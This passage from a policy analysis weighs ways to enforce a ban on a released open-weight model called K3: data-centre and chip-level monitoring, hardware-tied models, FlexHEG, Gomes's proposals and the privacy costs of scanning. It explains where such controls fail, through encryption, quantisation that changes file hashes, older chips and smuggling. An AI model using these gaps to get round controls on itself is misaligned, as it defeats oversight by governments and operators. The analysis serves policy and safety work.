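A cloud company that sells answers from K3 knows which model it is running, and a government can order it to stop. A company that rents out machines may not know what its customers run on them. It could check the files in its storage against a list of hashes, or use a fingerprint to recognise derivatives, but neither method works on files that a customer has encrypted with a key the company doesn't have.

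In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how close various controls were to being usable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. A "high" rating means no technical obstacle remains, and a "low" rating means no working prototype exists. They call the ratings preliminary. The last column of the table applies each control to K3.

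| Control | Readiness | What it could do about existing copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whole data centres | High | Find large jobs, but not easily show which model is running |
| Monitoring software on the machines | Low | Recognise K3 where the software is installed |
| Limits built into chips | Low | Block K3, mostly on new chips |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Nothing, because K3 is not tied to any hardware |
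| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Little, because K3 is too large for them |

Data-centre monitoring scored well partly because it can rely on outside measurements, such as a building's electricity use, which can help show whether a customer is training a huge model. These measurements are much less useful for enforcing a ban on K3, because another large model running on the same 32 chips might look almost the same from outside.

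A provider could also ask customers what they plan to run and close the accounts of those who lie. This would probably stop most established companies, because they have contracts and reputations to protect. It would do less to stop a customer who rents from a provider in a country without the ban.

### Tying a model to hardware

A developer could also design a model to run only on particular machines, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. Casper and colleagues think this could help only in niche cases, partly because users would need specialised, secure hardware. They add that such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because people could not run it independently.

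The same is true of two related methods. In a *split deployment*, the user holds part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on a server that the developer can switch off. Attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and constant traffic between the parts slows the model down. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work with data that stays encrypted, so a developer could release an encrypted model and still control who can use it. Existing versions handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

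A chip could instead run only models that an authority had approved, identifying them by their file hashes. A quantised copy of K3 would fail this check because quantisation changes the hash. But the chip would also block every harmless fine-tuned model until the authority approved it, and Hugging Face alone would add more than a thousand models a day to the queue.

### The argument for governing chips

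In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should move their controls from model files to hardware. Files are easy to copy across borders, he writes, while chips are physical objects made by very few manufacturers. He expects restrictions on open models to push people towards unsupervised tools and foreign providers, and to leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies.

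He proposes three initial rules for new chips, which would have to log large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and check in regularly with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. For machines without an internet connection, a licence stored on the hardware could expire unless someone renewed it.

Part of this technology exists in the form of *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running. But most versions work on ordinary processors, and in tests that Gomes cites, AI chips were on average 12 times as fast. Cloud customers also use these environments to hide their data from the company that owns the machine, so the environments could make a provider's checks harder unless the rules required customers to reveal which model was inside.

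FlexHEG, the more ambitious system that Gomes favours, is still a proposal. It would put a tamper-proof case around an AI chip and add a second processor to enforce the rules. Gomes thinks the main barrier is persuading manufacturers to adopt such systems. Barnett and colleagues give limits built into chips a low rating, which suggests that the engineering is a serious barrier too.

His evidence that restrictions drive people elsewhere is also weaker than it looks. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey concerns workplace rules, and many of the tools were probably hosted chatbots. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $25,000 each, that is roughly 6,400 chips, enough to run 200 copies of K3. The smuggling is better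 evidence of people evading controls on hardware than on files.

The biggest difficulty is the chips that people already own. Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years, and compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. That works for future models that need newer chips, but the chips that can run K3 today will still be able to run it later. If a million older AI chips remained in use and owners scrapped a fifth of those remaining each year, about 328,000 would be left after five years. If they were all like the H100, they could still run more than 10,000 copies of K3 at once.

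Small models would escape for even longer because, as Gomes notes, people can run quantised versions on consumer hardware. His rule for the most capable models also conflicts with his aim of keeping weights widely available, because if a model runs only on registered installations, people can download the file but can't freely use it.

Hardware controls make more sense for future training runs and for new models that need the newest chips. They would let whoever runs them shut down computing for political reasons or spy on legitimate research. Gomes would therefore require independent audits, rules that expire unless renewed, and approval from several parties for any shutdown. Those safeguards are worth having, but a government that controlled all the parties could ignore them.

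### The privacy cost of looking

Scanning a public upload intrudes little on privacy, because the uploader has already offered the file to everyone. However, the host could keep a record of who uploads what, which might deter some researchers.

Scanning rented servers is intrusive because the same storage may hold patient records or a company's unpublished model, and the provider's staff would have to read at least part of each model file to compute a fingerprint. A hash check is less intrusive because the provider's computer can discard every result that doesn't match, but it misses derivative models. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking of models could lead to surveillance of legitimate research and users.

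Personal computers are the worst place to scan. Suppose a government scans 100 million home computers for a model that 10,000 people have, using a test that detects 95 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of computers without one. It would find 9,500 holders and wrongly flag about 100,000 other people. About 9 per cent of the flags would be right, the same as on the hosting site, but a wrong flag could lead to a police search of someone's home. Whoever controlled the software could also make it search for other things later.

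If the law allows possession, even the 9,500 correct flags would not show that anyone had committed an offence. A government that bans only distribution therefore has little reason to scan home computers, and can concentrate on places where people offer the model to others. A possession ban would give it a reason to scan them, although a legislature could still forbid such scans.
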